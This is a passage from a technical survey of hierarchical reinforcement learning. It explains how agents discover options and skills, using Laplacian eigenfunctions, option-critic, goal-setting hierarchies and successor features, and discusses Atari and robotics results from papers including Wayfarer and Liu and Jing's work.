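Here $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a normalised version of the Laplacian, and the $o(1)$ term vanishes as the graph grows. The eigenvalue is larger when the graph is better connected. Their algorithm takes the states with the largest and smallest values in the corresponding eigenvector, adds an option in each direction between them, recomputes the eigenvector for the enlarged graph, and repeats. They call the added options covering options.

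In the corridor, the algorithm adds an option that links the two ends. Without options, a random walk that starts in a middle cell needs 11 moves on average to visit all four cells. With the option, the average falls to 6.5 if the agent is equally likely to take the option or step back when it reaches an end.

On the four-room grid, eight covering options reduced the expected cover time from 1,094.8 to 672.0, and eight eigenoptions reduced it to 695.9. For this comparison, Jinnai and colleagues restricted each eigenoption to start in a single state, as covering options do, although the original eigenoptions can start almost anywhere. Their guarantee applies only to a bound on the cover time, and adding an edge to a graph can increase the cover time itself.

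### Options that extend the map

Most of these experiments gave the algorithm the complete graph, but an agent that has seen only one room can map only that room. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop that addresses this problem. The agent collects experience, learns a representation from it, turns the representation into intrinsic rewards, and trains options on those rewards. It then explores again with the new options, which gives it better data for the next representation.

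A simulated pinball table illustrates the loop of exploring and learning options. In the first round, a random walk rarely got through the narrow passages. The agent learned an option that took it to the edge of the region it had visited, and in the second round random steps from there led into parts of the table it had hardly reached before.

Computing eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, which is impractical for a video game. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, trained a neural network to output approximate eigenvectors (called eigenfunctions when they take an observation as input). The training loss penalises changes in the outputs between successive observations and correlation among the outputs. Eigenoptions stop when the estimated value of continuing reaches zero, but a neural network's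 estimates are too rough for that, so Klissarov and Machado's options stop at random, after ten steps on average.

Their agent used the options only for exploration, sometimes running a random option where an ordinary agent would take a random action. It did as well as or better than several established exploration methods in small mazes, and it adapted faster when most of the hallways closed partway through training. An agent using DIAYN's skills, with the same amount of pretraining, did no better than one without options. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to collect keys in a maze of deadly rooms, their agent scored 2,500 within a few million steps. Klissarov and Machado note that another method, RND, exceeds that score when it trains for 200 million steps.

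### Wayfarer

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that also learns when its options are worth using. Wayfarer plays Atari games from screen images and trains three neural networks together on one store of past experience.

1. The representation network turns a screen image into estimates of the six smoothest eigenfunctions.
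2. The skill network learns ten options. The first eigenfunction is constant, so Wayfarer discards it, and each of the other five gives one option that raises it and one that lowers it. The reward is the change in the eigenfunction over three steps.
3. The main network estimates how much game score will follow from each of 28 choices, the 18 joystick actions and the ten options. It takes the choice with the highest estimate.

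A running option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. The main network then chooses again.

Wayfarer's options change as its representation changes, so an option that was once useful may later do something else. To deal with this, Lintunen and Machado have Wayfarer record the option in its stored experience on the step where the option starts, and the joystick action on every later step. The main network therefore learns the value of both the option and the individual actions within it, and can keep a good sequence of actions after the option that produced it has changed. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent favoured options soon after it first entered a room and single actions once the room was familiar.

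Wayfarer has no separate discovery phase, so the experience spent on learning options counts in every comparison, though the extra computation does not.

### Scores on ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on the ten Atari games of the "challenging set", which other researchers had picked because progress on them was slow. They used the same settings for every game and ran each game five times, with each run lasting 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. They measured performance as the average score over the last tenth of training.

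Wayfarer was compared with Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV3. Rainbow and IQN learn the values of single actions, and Wayfarer's main network combines components of both. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it, and it gathers data from several copies of the game at once. The table gives the average over the middle half of each agent's runs.

| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
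|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,023 | 18,891 | 34,682 | 5,086 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 1,998 | 4,327 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −41.7 | −0.1 | −2.9 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 171 | 28,539 | 38,750 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,708 | −15,906 | −29,957 | −29,724 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,091 | 1,932 | 5,859 | 1,934 |
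| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 472 | 0 | 1,623 |

Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 0.65. It did better than Rainbow and IQN overall and about as well as DreamerV3.

The advantage over Rainbow comes entirely from Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where Rainbow scored almost nothing. Wayfarer scored lower than Rainbow in the other seven games, slightly in some and by a lot in others. In Skiing it did worse than random play, which scores −17,098, and in Beam Rider it got less than a third of Rainbow's score. The options seem to help most in games where a player has to travel through many distinct places before scoring.

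The Rainbow and IQN scores come from earlier published runs under different conditions from Wayfarer's. Those agents received a signal when they lost a life, had fewer actions to choose from, and played without "sticky" actions, where the console sometimes repeats the last action instead of the new one. These differences probably favoured the older agents, so they don't explain Wayfarer's lead.

### How much the options contribute

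To measure how much the options contribute, Lintunen and Machado separately tuned a version of Wayfarer without them and trained it on each game in three runs of 100 million frames. The full agent scored 2.51 times as high by the median, 1.44 times by the interquartile mean and 1.21 times by the mean. With only ten games, the median depends on the two middle scores, and a jump in either can move it a lot. The other two figures are probably a better guide to the typical gain.

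Another version used the options only for exploration, as Klissarov and Machado had done. It was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. This version also explored by taking random actions, whereas Wayfarer adds noise to its value estimates. When both versions explored with random actions, learning the options' values seemed to help only slightly, which is weak evidence that options speed up credit assignment.

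To inspect the options, Lintunen and Machado let each one run without stopping. In Private Eye, a single option steered the detective through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. After 6% of training, it already reached the gun, a key item that takes about 600 correct joystick actions to get. In normal play, the option would stop after a third of a second, so the main network would have to choose it about 120 times in a row to cover the same route.

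Lintunen and Machado also took options the agent had learned when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and ran them in rooms it had never entered. One option went right and down ladders, another went left along ropes, and both avoided the skulls that kill the player. They picked these two as examples and call this kind of evidence anecdotal.

Pitfall! is a jungle game in which the player has to find treasure. A fifth of the way through training, one of Wayfarer's options could cross a deadly puddle, another could jump over holes and climb out of those it fell into, and a third travelled underground. But the agent did not learn to collect treasure and never achieved a positive score, while the human reference is 6,464. It did learn to avoid losing points, scoring −2.9 compared with −229 for random play.

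### Clocks and traffic

Smoothness is a proxy objective, and it fails when something in the environment changes slowly whatever the agent does. Suppose the four-cell corridor has a clock that runs down over 100 steps, and the agent observes both the clock and its own position. Smoothness here is a function's average squared change per step, with every function scaled to the same variance. If the agent moves left or right at random and stays put when it hits a wall, the smoothest function of its position changes by 0.59 and the smoothest function of the clock by 0.001. The clock's first 24 eigenfunctions are all smoother than any that depends on position, so an agent that learns five eigenfunctions would learn only functions of the clock.

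The Laplacian depends on how observations change over time, whether or not the agent caused the change. One of its eigenfunctions can therefore track something the agent doesn't control, such as a clock. An option trained on such an eigenfunction earns the same reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful. METRA's skills, by contrast, earn no reward from a clock.

In Freeway, the chicken can only move up or down while cars drive past. When Lintunen and Machado learned the representation directly from the images, the smoothest useful eigenfunction followed the two slowest cars, so the pair of options trained on it could have collected reward for car movements that the chicken cannot affect.

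Their fix is inverse-dynamics prediction. The representation network gets two images from the same episode, about ten steps apart on average, and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Passing cars don't help predict that action but the chicken's position does, so training encourages the network's shared layers to represent the chicken's position. They then compute the eigenfunctions from those layers. With this change, the smoothest useful eigenfunction in Freeway followed only the chicken's height. Removing the prediction task lowered Wayfarer's overall score.

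The prediction task has its own built-in assumption, that options should be built around things that reveal the agent's recent actions. A chicken crossing a road needs to find a gap in the traffic, but representing the gap doesn't help the network with the task, so Wayfarer is unlikely to discover an option for waiting until the road is clear. The main network receives the full image and can still learn to wait, one action at a time. Delayed consequences are also a problem because fewer than 1% of the image pairs are more than 50 steps apart. A door that opens a minute after the agent pulls a lever would hardly affect training.

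The same assumption could cause trouble for a robot arm. Its joint movements usually reveal its last action, so training does little to make the network track a cup on the table. LSD's skills similarly moved the gripper but not the object. The arm would also earn reward from a useless dial that it can turn slowly, as it would under METRA.

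## Learning options from the task reward

Training options on the task's own reward is appealing because nobody has to invent an objective for them. An arm rewarded only for clearing the table would have no reason to keep turning a useless dial. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to train options this way by gradient ascent. The agent starts with a fixed number of untrained options. As it learns the task, it adjusts the options' policies, their stopping rules and the controller that chooses among them. According to the paper, a person only has to specify the number of options.

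### How option-critic works

Option-critic estimates how much reward will follow from the agent's choices. The value of running option $o$ in state $s$ is the average value of the actions its policy $\pi_o$ might take:

$$Q(s,o) = \sum_a \pi_o(a|s)\,Q(s,o,a)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of arriving in the next state with option $o$ still running:

$$Q(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,U(o,s')$$

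On arrival, the option stops with probability $\beta_o(s')$. If it stops, the controller chooses again, which is worth $V(s')$:

$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

Suppose continuing with "reach" is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.8, because the hand has already arrived at the object. If "reach" stops half the time, $U$ is 0.7.

Bacon and colleagues derived a gradient for each part of an option. The intra-option policy gradient is

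$$\sum_{s,o}\mu(s,o)\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a|s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q(s,o,a)$$

where $\theta$ are the policy's parameters and $\mu(s,o)$ is the discounted amount of time the agent spends in state $s$ running option $o$. Following it makes valuable actions more likely. Because $Q(s,o,a)$ includes everything that happens after the option stops, "reach" improves only if it helps the agent clear the table.

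The termination gradient, for the stopping rule's parameters $\vartheta$, is

$$-\sum_{s',o}\mu(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

Here $\mu$ is shifted by one step, because the agent decides on arrival whether to stop. $A$ is the advantage of continuing over choosing again. For "reach", $A = 0.6-0.8=-0.2$, so training raises the probability of stopping there.

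Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid. The goal stayed in a doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random spot in one room. On average over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as agents using single moves and recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as useful. On Atari, an agent with eight options beat the original DQN, an early deep learning agent that chooses single joystick actions, in three of four games.

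### Why options shrink to single steps

Bacon and colleagues also found that options tend to get shorter during training. If the controller always picks the best option, $V(s)$ is that option's value, so no option has a positive advantage. The termination gradient can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

Suppose two options have values of 0.80 and 0.79 in some state. Training makes the weaker one stop more often, because its advantage is −0.01, but leaves the stronger one's stopping rule unchanged, because its advantage is zero. If noise later reverses the two estimates, training raises the other option's probability of stopping too. After enough reversals, both options stop at every step. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) also attributes part of this collapse to noisy value estimates.

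More accurate estimates wouldn't give the agent a reason to keep options long. Stopping an option doesn't lower the return, since the controller can pick the same option again, and primitive actions can already express an optimal policy.

If the controller instead explores by picking at random 10% of the time, $V$ in the example is 0.7995, and the stronger option has a positive advantage of 0.0005. Training then makes that option continue, so the controller gets fewer chances to try the other one. Liu and Jing (2026) prove versions of both results in *When Do Options Help?*. If the stopping rule and the controller use the same values, a rule that maximises return stops at every step. If only the controller's values account for exploration, the rule can prevent it. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows in proportion to training time, while an agent that chooses again at every step loses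 far less.

### Why one option can take over

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) points out that options trained on the task reward can also collapse in the opposite way, with one option learning to solve the whole task and the others going unused.

This happens because the policy gradient weights each option's update by $\mu(s,o)$, which is zero for an option the agent never runs, so that option gets no training. Suppose one of eight options does slightly better early on, and the controller picks the best option 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The better option is then chosen about 91% of the time and each of the others 1.25%, so it gets about 73 times as much training as any other. This is the Matthew effect that Eysenbach and colleagues found when they let skill probabilities adapt. The task reward doesn't prevent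 it, because a single policy that solves the task gets as much reward as eight that solve it together.

### Charging for each switch

To lengthen their options, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this addition in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, so they penalize the agent by a deliberation cost $\eta$ each time an option stops. This penalty adds $\eta$ to the advantage in the termination gradient. With $\eta = 0.02$, the advantage of the option worth 0.79 becomes about $-0.01+0.02=0.01$, so the option continues. It stops only when choosing again is better by more than 0.02.

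Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability 0.9 at each step and $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted length is $1/(1-0.99\times0.9)\approx 9.2$ steps, and the penalty is about 0.002 per step.

Without the charge, the probability of stopping quickly rose to 100% in Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments. With it, an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, kept the same option along corridors and changed at intersections. The scores depended heavily on the size of the charge. These are the final scores in two other games when the agent took the cost of all future switches into account:

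| Deliberation cost | Asterix | Hero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,950 | 2,625 |
| 0.005 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 0.010 | 700 | 13,835 |
| 0.015 | 3,500 | 14,275 |
| 0.020 | 6,800 | 13,970 |
| 0.025 | 8,700 | 13,630 |
| 0.030 | 2,450 | 19,745 |

Each entry is a single score with no margin of error, so some of the jumps may be due to chance. A3C, the agent without options that Harb and colleagues built on, scored 28,766 in Hero. That is higher than any version with options, although A3C started its games under different conditions.

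The deliberation cost is based on the assumption that longer options are better. It is also measured in units of reward, so games with larger rewards need a larger deliberation cost. The designer no longer writes the options but still has to choose a number that sets how long they last.

### Ending in a predictable place

Harutyunyan and colleagues train only the option's policy on the task reward. Their termination critic trains the stopping rule to make the option's final state $S_f$ predictable, by minimising the entropy $H(S_f|o)$. The entropy is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ for an option that is equally likely to stop in any of 20 states, and zero for one that always stops in the same state. This is meant to make planning easier by having each option lead to a small set of states.

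The objective does not depend on which place the option ends in, so a corner scores as well as a doorway. In practice, the algorithm favours the states the option visits most. Never stopping is another trivial solution. The algorithm avoided it in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues had no general way to rule it out.

The termination critic learned faster than Harb and colleagues' method in the four rooms, where the goal moved among eight locations and only the controller, not the options, could observe it. The termination critic's options stopped in small, distinct regions, while the other method's stopping probabilities tended to settle at zero or one. In a separate planning test, the termination critic's options did about as well as options that walk to randomly chosen cells and reliably stop there. This suggests that the benefit came more from stopping reliably than from choosing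 good places to stop.

This repair brings back part of an unsupervised objective. From a fixed starting state, VIC maximises $H(S_f)-H(S_f|Z)$, and the termination critic keeps only the second term, which favours options with predictable final states. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) replaces predictability with diversity, and *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) makes options stop where the available options behave differently. To prevent collapse, these methods add proxy objectives similar to those that training on the task reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

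### Giving the lower level a goal

Other methods have the higher level set goals and reward the lower level for reaching them. In FeUdal Networks, a network called the Manager turns each observation into a vector $m_t$ and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of those vectors. A second network, the Worker, chooses the primitive actions. Its intrinsic reward measures how well recent changes in $m$ line up with recent goals:

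$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(m_t - m_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big), \qquad c = 10$$

The Manager learns which directions lead to more task reward. The Worker maximises the task reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues train the two levels separately because training the whole network on the task reward alone would make the goals internal signals with no particular meaning. They report much higher Atari scores than option-critic's.

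The Worker's reward resembles METRA's, which is also given for moving a learned representation in a given direction. But the Worker's reward is a cosine, so a small movement in the right direction is rewarded as much as a large one.

HIRO (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018, in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*) sets goals directly in the state space instead of learning a goal space. Every $c$ steps, the higher level outputs a desired change in state, and the lower level's reward is the negative of the remaining distance to that goal. If the goal is to move 3 metres forward and the robot moves half a metre, the reward is −2.5 and the remaining goal is 2.5 metres.

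HIRO also reuses old experience, which causes a problem because the lower level keeps improving. Suppose the higher level once set a goal of moving 3 metres and the untrained lower level moved only 1 metre. Training the higher level on that record would now wrongly link a 3-metre goal to 1 metre of movement. HIRO therefore replaces the old goal with whichever of ten candidates makes the recorded actions most likely under the current lower level. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) argues that the current lower level may be unable to reproduce those actions under any goal, so errors still build up.

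Nachum and colleagues report that HIRO learned to make a simulated ant push a block aside or use one as a bridge within a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real-time interaction.

Both methods largely avoid option-critic's collapse by replacing the learned stopping rule with a fixed timescale and rewarding the lower level for following its goals. The designer sets the timescale, and in HIRO the designer also chose which quantities a goal could include. For the ant, these were the positions of the body and joints but not their speeds.

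### What the extra options were doing

Option-critic's best-known result is that agents with more options reach a goal in the four rooms faster. Liu and Jing (September 2026) tested whether this happens because options last for many steps. They forced every option to stop after each step, and in a second version they also made the agent take a random action 10% of the time during training. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal after training, with a limit of 1,000.

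| Options | Learned stopping | Stopping at every step | Stopping at every step, random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Learning when to stop an option made almost no difference. Adding options improved the agent even when no option lasted longer than one step, and an agent with one option and enough exploration outperformed an agent with eight options and too little exploration.

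Liu and Jing trace this to what they call policy necrosis. The original settings make an option's policy so sensitive that an advantage of 0.008 raises one of four equally likely actions to a probability of about 0.71. The option soon stops trying the other actions, so it never learns that they are better. In the noisiest version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, regardless of the number of options. But with eight options, only 4% of states had all of them stuck, so the controller usually had a sound one available. It still chose a stuck option over a sound one in 43% of states.

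This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of the four-room result. A neural-network version showed the same benefit from exploration in two continuous four-room tasks. But Liu and Jing trained every agent on a single fixed goal, so their results don't show whether learned options help with later tasks. Their proofs also cover only stopping rules trained on return. They call the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps, but leave open whether either can be shown to help.

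Researchers were still building on these ideas in 2026. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic to neural networks that send each input to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Wayfarer learns its options from the structure of the environment and uses the game score only to decide when to run them. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) argue that committing to an option still helps an agent explore while it gathers experience.

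### What the real reward can and cannot teach

Options trained on the task reward inherit its mistakes. For example, option-critic can learn an option that sweeps cups off the table, and the termination gradient won't make it stop as long as sweeping yields the most reward.

Option-critic also learns nothing until it receives a reward. If the value estimates start at zero and no reward arrives, every $Q$ and every advantage stays at zero, and so do both gradients. HIRO's lower level can learn to reach goals without any task reward, but its higher level can't learn which goals are worth setting.

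Finally, the options are specialized to the task they were trained on. An arm that learns to clear a table gets no reward for placing objects gently, so its options may not help it set the table. Bacon and colleagues' test with a moving goal shows some reuse, but all the new goals were in one room of the same grid. Harutyunyan and colleagues got more general options by training on eight goals and hiding the current one from the options. This approach requires someone to choose training tasks that resemble those the agent will meet later.

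## Using learned skills on a new task

An agent that has learned skills without a reward still has to work out how to use them on a new task. It can try its skills and keep the one that scores best, either unchanged or after further training on the task. It can also train a controller that switches among the skills, or calculate a suitable skill code from the reward without trying any skill first.

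### Picking one skill and training it further

An agent with 50 skills and 1,000-step episodes can try every skill once in 50,000 steps, then keep the one with the highest return. That is enough if one of the skills already does the task. Often none does, because maximising mutual information yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, far fewer than the policies that tasks can call for.

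Fine-tuning starts with the best skill and continues training its network on the task's reward. Eysenbach and colleagues did this on half-cheetah, hopper and ant, with five random seeds. On all three, the fine-tuned agent learned the benchmark task faster than one that started from random weights, though the learning curves leave out the steps spent discovering the skills.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), released in 2021, made this procedure a standard test. It has 12 tasks on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a quadruped and the Jaco robot arm. The agent gets 2 million steps without a reward and then 100,000 steps on each task with one. Researchers divide its score by that of an expert agent trained on the task from scratch for 2 million steps, so a score of 1 means the agent matched the expert with a twentieth as many steps on the task. Because pretraining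 takes as many steps as training one expert, it would save steps overall from the second task on the same body if fine-tuned agents matched the expert.

CIC, which adds an exploration bonus to mutual information, was one of the stronger early skill-discovery methods on URLB. By 2026 it was still the closest rival of its kind to DiMS, which Ma, Xuan and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A DiMS skill code has three parts: a random vector that sets the positions of several clusters, an index that picks a cluster, and a second vector that picks a point within it. A variational autoencoder learns this arrangement from the states the agent visits. The agent earns reward for reaching states that the autoencoder links to its code, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states.

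Ma and colleagues compared 11 methods with ten seeds per task, and DiMS had the highest aggregate score. It beat CIC on the robot arm (p = 0.03) but did slightly worse than CIC on the walker. They suggest that the walker has fewer useful behaviours to tell apart, so the richer code may hurt performance there. Replacing the mixture with a plain set of discrete codes lowered the score, as did using an exploration bonus that needs a second skill code.

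They also found that an agent's score depends on how it picks its skill. Their agents spent the first 4,000 fine-tuning steps testing 40 randomly drawn skills for 100 steps each, and returned to the starting state before every test. DIAYN scored noticeably higher this way than in the original URLB results, where the agent changed skills partway through an episode. Some of DIAYN's reputation for weak transfer therefore comes from how researchers chose among its skills.

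URLB provides little evidence about whether learned skills can replace hand-designed actions. After the selection phase, the agent keeps only one skill and controls the joints directly, so the benchmark measures whether pretraining gives a network good starting weights. It applies the same test to methods that explore without learning skills.

### Switching among skills

A controller uses the whole set of skills. The skills usually stay frozen, so only the controller learns from the task's reward.

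Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN skills on two new tasks, with a controller choosing among them. In the first, half-cheetah has to bound over boxes 25 cm high and spaced 3 metres apart, and the controller chooses a skill every 10 steps. In the second, the ant has to visit five waypoints at the corners of a 4-metre square in a fixed order, and the controller chooses every 100 steps. The ant earns a reward of 1 for coming within half a metre of the correct waypoint and nothing otherwise, so the maximum is 5.

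On both tasks, the controller outperformed three agents without skills. Two of these, TRPO and SAC, are standard learning algorithms, and the third, VIME, adds an exploration bonus.

The ant did better still when Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the body. They present this as a simple way to add prior knowledge when it is available, so their strongest ant result relied on a designer's knowledge of the task. The hurdle result is also less secure than it looks, because Park, Choi and colleagues later found that a controller did worse on hurdles with DIAYN skills that had trained for longer.

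### What a fixed set of skills costs

For example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. It has 20 steps and earns 1 for each step that ends in cell 7. With the primitive actions "left", "right" and "stay", it walks right for seven steps, earns its first reward on the seventh, and stays there for the remaining 13, for a total reward of 14.

With two skills, "left" and "right", that each last five steps, the agent makes four choices, always from cell 0, 5 or 10. Running "right" twice takes it to cell 10 and through cell 7 once. Running "left" and then "right" takes it back to cell 5 and up again, passing cell 7 once each way. The first choice cannot reach cell 7, so the best possible total is 3, however long the agent trains.

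Adding the primitive actions to the set makes the optimal behavior possible again, since the agent can run "right" once, take two single steps, and stay. But the agent then has more possibilities to search. Four choices between two skills make 16 sequences, while 20 choices among three primitive actions make about 3.5 billion. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as the usual trade-off in hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent gives up some performance to learn from less experience.

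A simpler change is to keep the two skills but let the controller choose again at every step. The agent then goes right for seven steps and alternates between the skills, landing in cell 7 every other step, for a total of 7. Of the 11 points it originally lost, 4 came from having to finish each skill and 7 from having no skill that stands still.

### Training for one way of running skills and using another

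Interrupting a skill can recover more than that if the controller was trained for interruption. Liu and Jing separate the two effects in their analysis of semi-Markov suboptimality, the loss from treating each skill as one indivisible decision.

Their example is a ring-shaped path around an obstacle. The agent starts on the bottom edge and loses 1 point per move until it reaches the goal in the top left corner, which is 12 moves away going left and 14 going right. The controller picks a subgoal exactly five moves away, and a lower-level policy walks there. Two corners can make the agent jump. Entering the bottom left has a 50% chance of moving it two cells further along, and entering the bottom right has a 50% chance of moving it up the whole right-hand side.

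A controller that must finish every subgoal does best by going left. Its first subgoal lies just past the corner, so a lucky jump overshoots it and the agent has to walk back, which means it needs 12 moves with or without the jump. If the same controller chooses again at every step, it keeps the benefit of the jump and needs 10 moves half of the time and 12 the other half, or 11 on average.

A controller trained to choose again at every step goes right instead. It steps into the corner and, if no jump happens, steps out and in again until one does. Entering the corner takes one move, failed attempts add two on average, and reaching the goal takes five more, for an average total of 8. If this controller has to finish its subgoals, it walks back after each jump and needs 14 moves.

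| How the controller trained | Finishes each subgoal | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| To finish each subgoal | −12 | −11 |
| To choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Liu and Jing call the difference between the returns of −12 and −11 execution suboptimality, and the difference between −11 and −8 policy suboptimality. They prove that the four returns always come in this order in a two-level hierarchy, although some may be equal. In deeper hierarchies, choosing again from the top can lower the return because the levels below may optimize different rewards.

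In a noisy version of the four-room grid, agents with eight options took 28.9 steps to reach the goal when they finished each option. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they chose again at every step, and agents that had also trained to choose at every step took 16.8. On an ant navigation task with added randomness, choosing again raised a goal-setting agent's success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% without further training. On three other robot tasks, the gain was only two or three percentage points. This fits the ring example, where committing to a subgoal hurts only because something unexpected can happen on the way.

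Agents that could choose a new option at every step from the start of training did less well because they explored less effectively. Liu and Jing therefore have agents finish each option while gathering experience, but train the controller to choose again at every step and use it that way after training. Their options were learned from the task reward, so the gains may differ in size for skills like DIAYN's. Such skills still have the same problem, since a controller that holds each ant skill for 100 steps cannot react if the ant trips on the tenth.

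### Calculating the skill from the reward

A controller needs many trials to learn which skill suits which state. An agent can skip them if it already knows what each skill leads to. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $r(s) = w^\top\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi(s)$ is a list of numbers such as the hand's height and speed. The successor features of a skill are the discounted totals of those numbers that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the skill:

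$$\psi_z(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The agent can learn $\psi_z$ before it knows of any task. When a task arrives, $w^\top\psi_z(s,a)$ gives the value of each action, so a new task amounts to a new vector $w$. As *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains, the agent can also combine several skills, through a step called generalised policy improvement:

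$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_z\; w^\top \psi_z(s,a)$$

Suppose the features in the corridor record which cell the agent is in, so that $w$ is 1 for cell 7 and 0 elsewhere, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. In cell 7, the action "stay" earns 1 immediately and nothing later, whichever skill follows. Moving right and then following the "left" skill earns 0.9, because the reward comes one step later. The agent therefore stays, and it makes the same choice at each later step. In every cell before 7 it moves right, so it earns 14 with the same two skills that earned 3 under a controller. This requires knowing the effect of "stay", which neither skill takes, so the agent must have tried that action during its reward-free experience.

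The features limit which tasks the agent can take on. If they recorded only which half of the corridor the agent was in, no $w$ could single out cell 7. Forward-backward representations address this by learning the features too. They use the successor measure, $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$, which is the expected discounted time the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. As *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) notes, an agent with this measure can evaluate that policy on any reward without further training.

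*BFM-Zero* (2025) describes the two networks involved. A forward network $F(s,a,z)$ and a backward network $B(s')$ each output $d$ numbers, and training aims for

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$. The value of an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over states. Inserting the approximation gives

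$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')$$

The sum doesn't depend on the current state or the action. It serves as the skill code for the task:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big], \qquad \pi_{z_r}(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

The agent can compute the code for a new task without moving, because it needs only a sample of stored states and the reward for each. If its data cover the corridor's 11 cells evenly and the reward is 1 in cell 7 and 0 elsewhere, the code is $B(7)/11$. If cell 3 also has a penalty of 1, the code becomes $(B(7)-B(3))/11$.

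Two weaknesses follow from the formula. A state missing from the training data has $\rho = 0$, so a reward there has no effect on the code. $B$ also outputs only $d$ numbers, so it has to compress. If it gives cells 7 and 8 the same vector, a reward in either cell produces the same code, and the agent may go to the wrong one.

This approach now underlies several controllers for humanoid robots, which researchers call behavioural foundation models. *BFM-Zero* learns from reward-free interaction in a simulator, and the same model can then track a motion or maximise a reward. Its skills also come partly from motion-capture recordings, because training pulls the robot's behaviour towards them. This follows an earlier method, FB-CPR, which *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* describes as grounding the skills in unlabelled recordings of behaviour. Training this way assumes that useful movements look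 like the recorded ones.

Other humanoid models start from goals instead. According to *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025), two of them each train one network to imitate existing controllers while hiding parts of the command, so that the network learns to act on partial instructions. Both models also handle new tasks without further training, but someone must first choose the forms a command can take.

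Older skill-discovery methods can infer a code too, from a goal or a demonstration. METRA points the code from the current state towards the goal. With DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues showed the discriminator the states from an expert's run and chose the skill most likely to have produced them:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \prod_t q_\phi(z\,|\,s_t)$$

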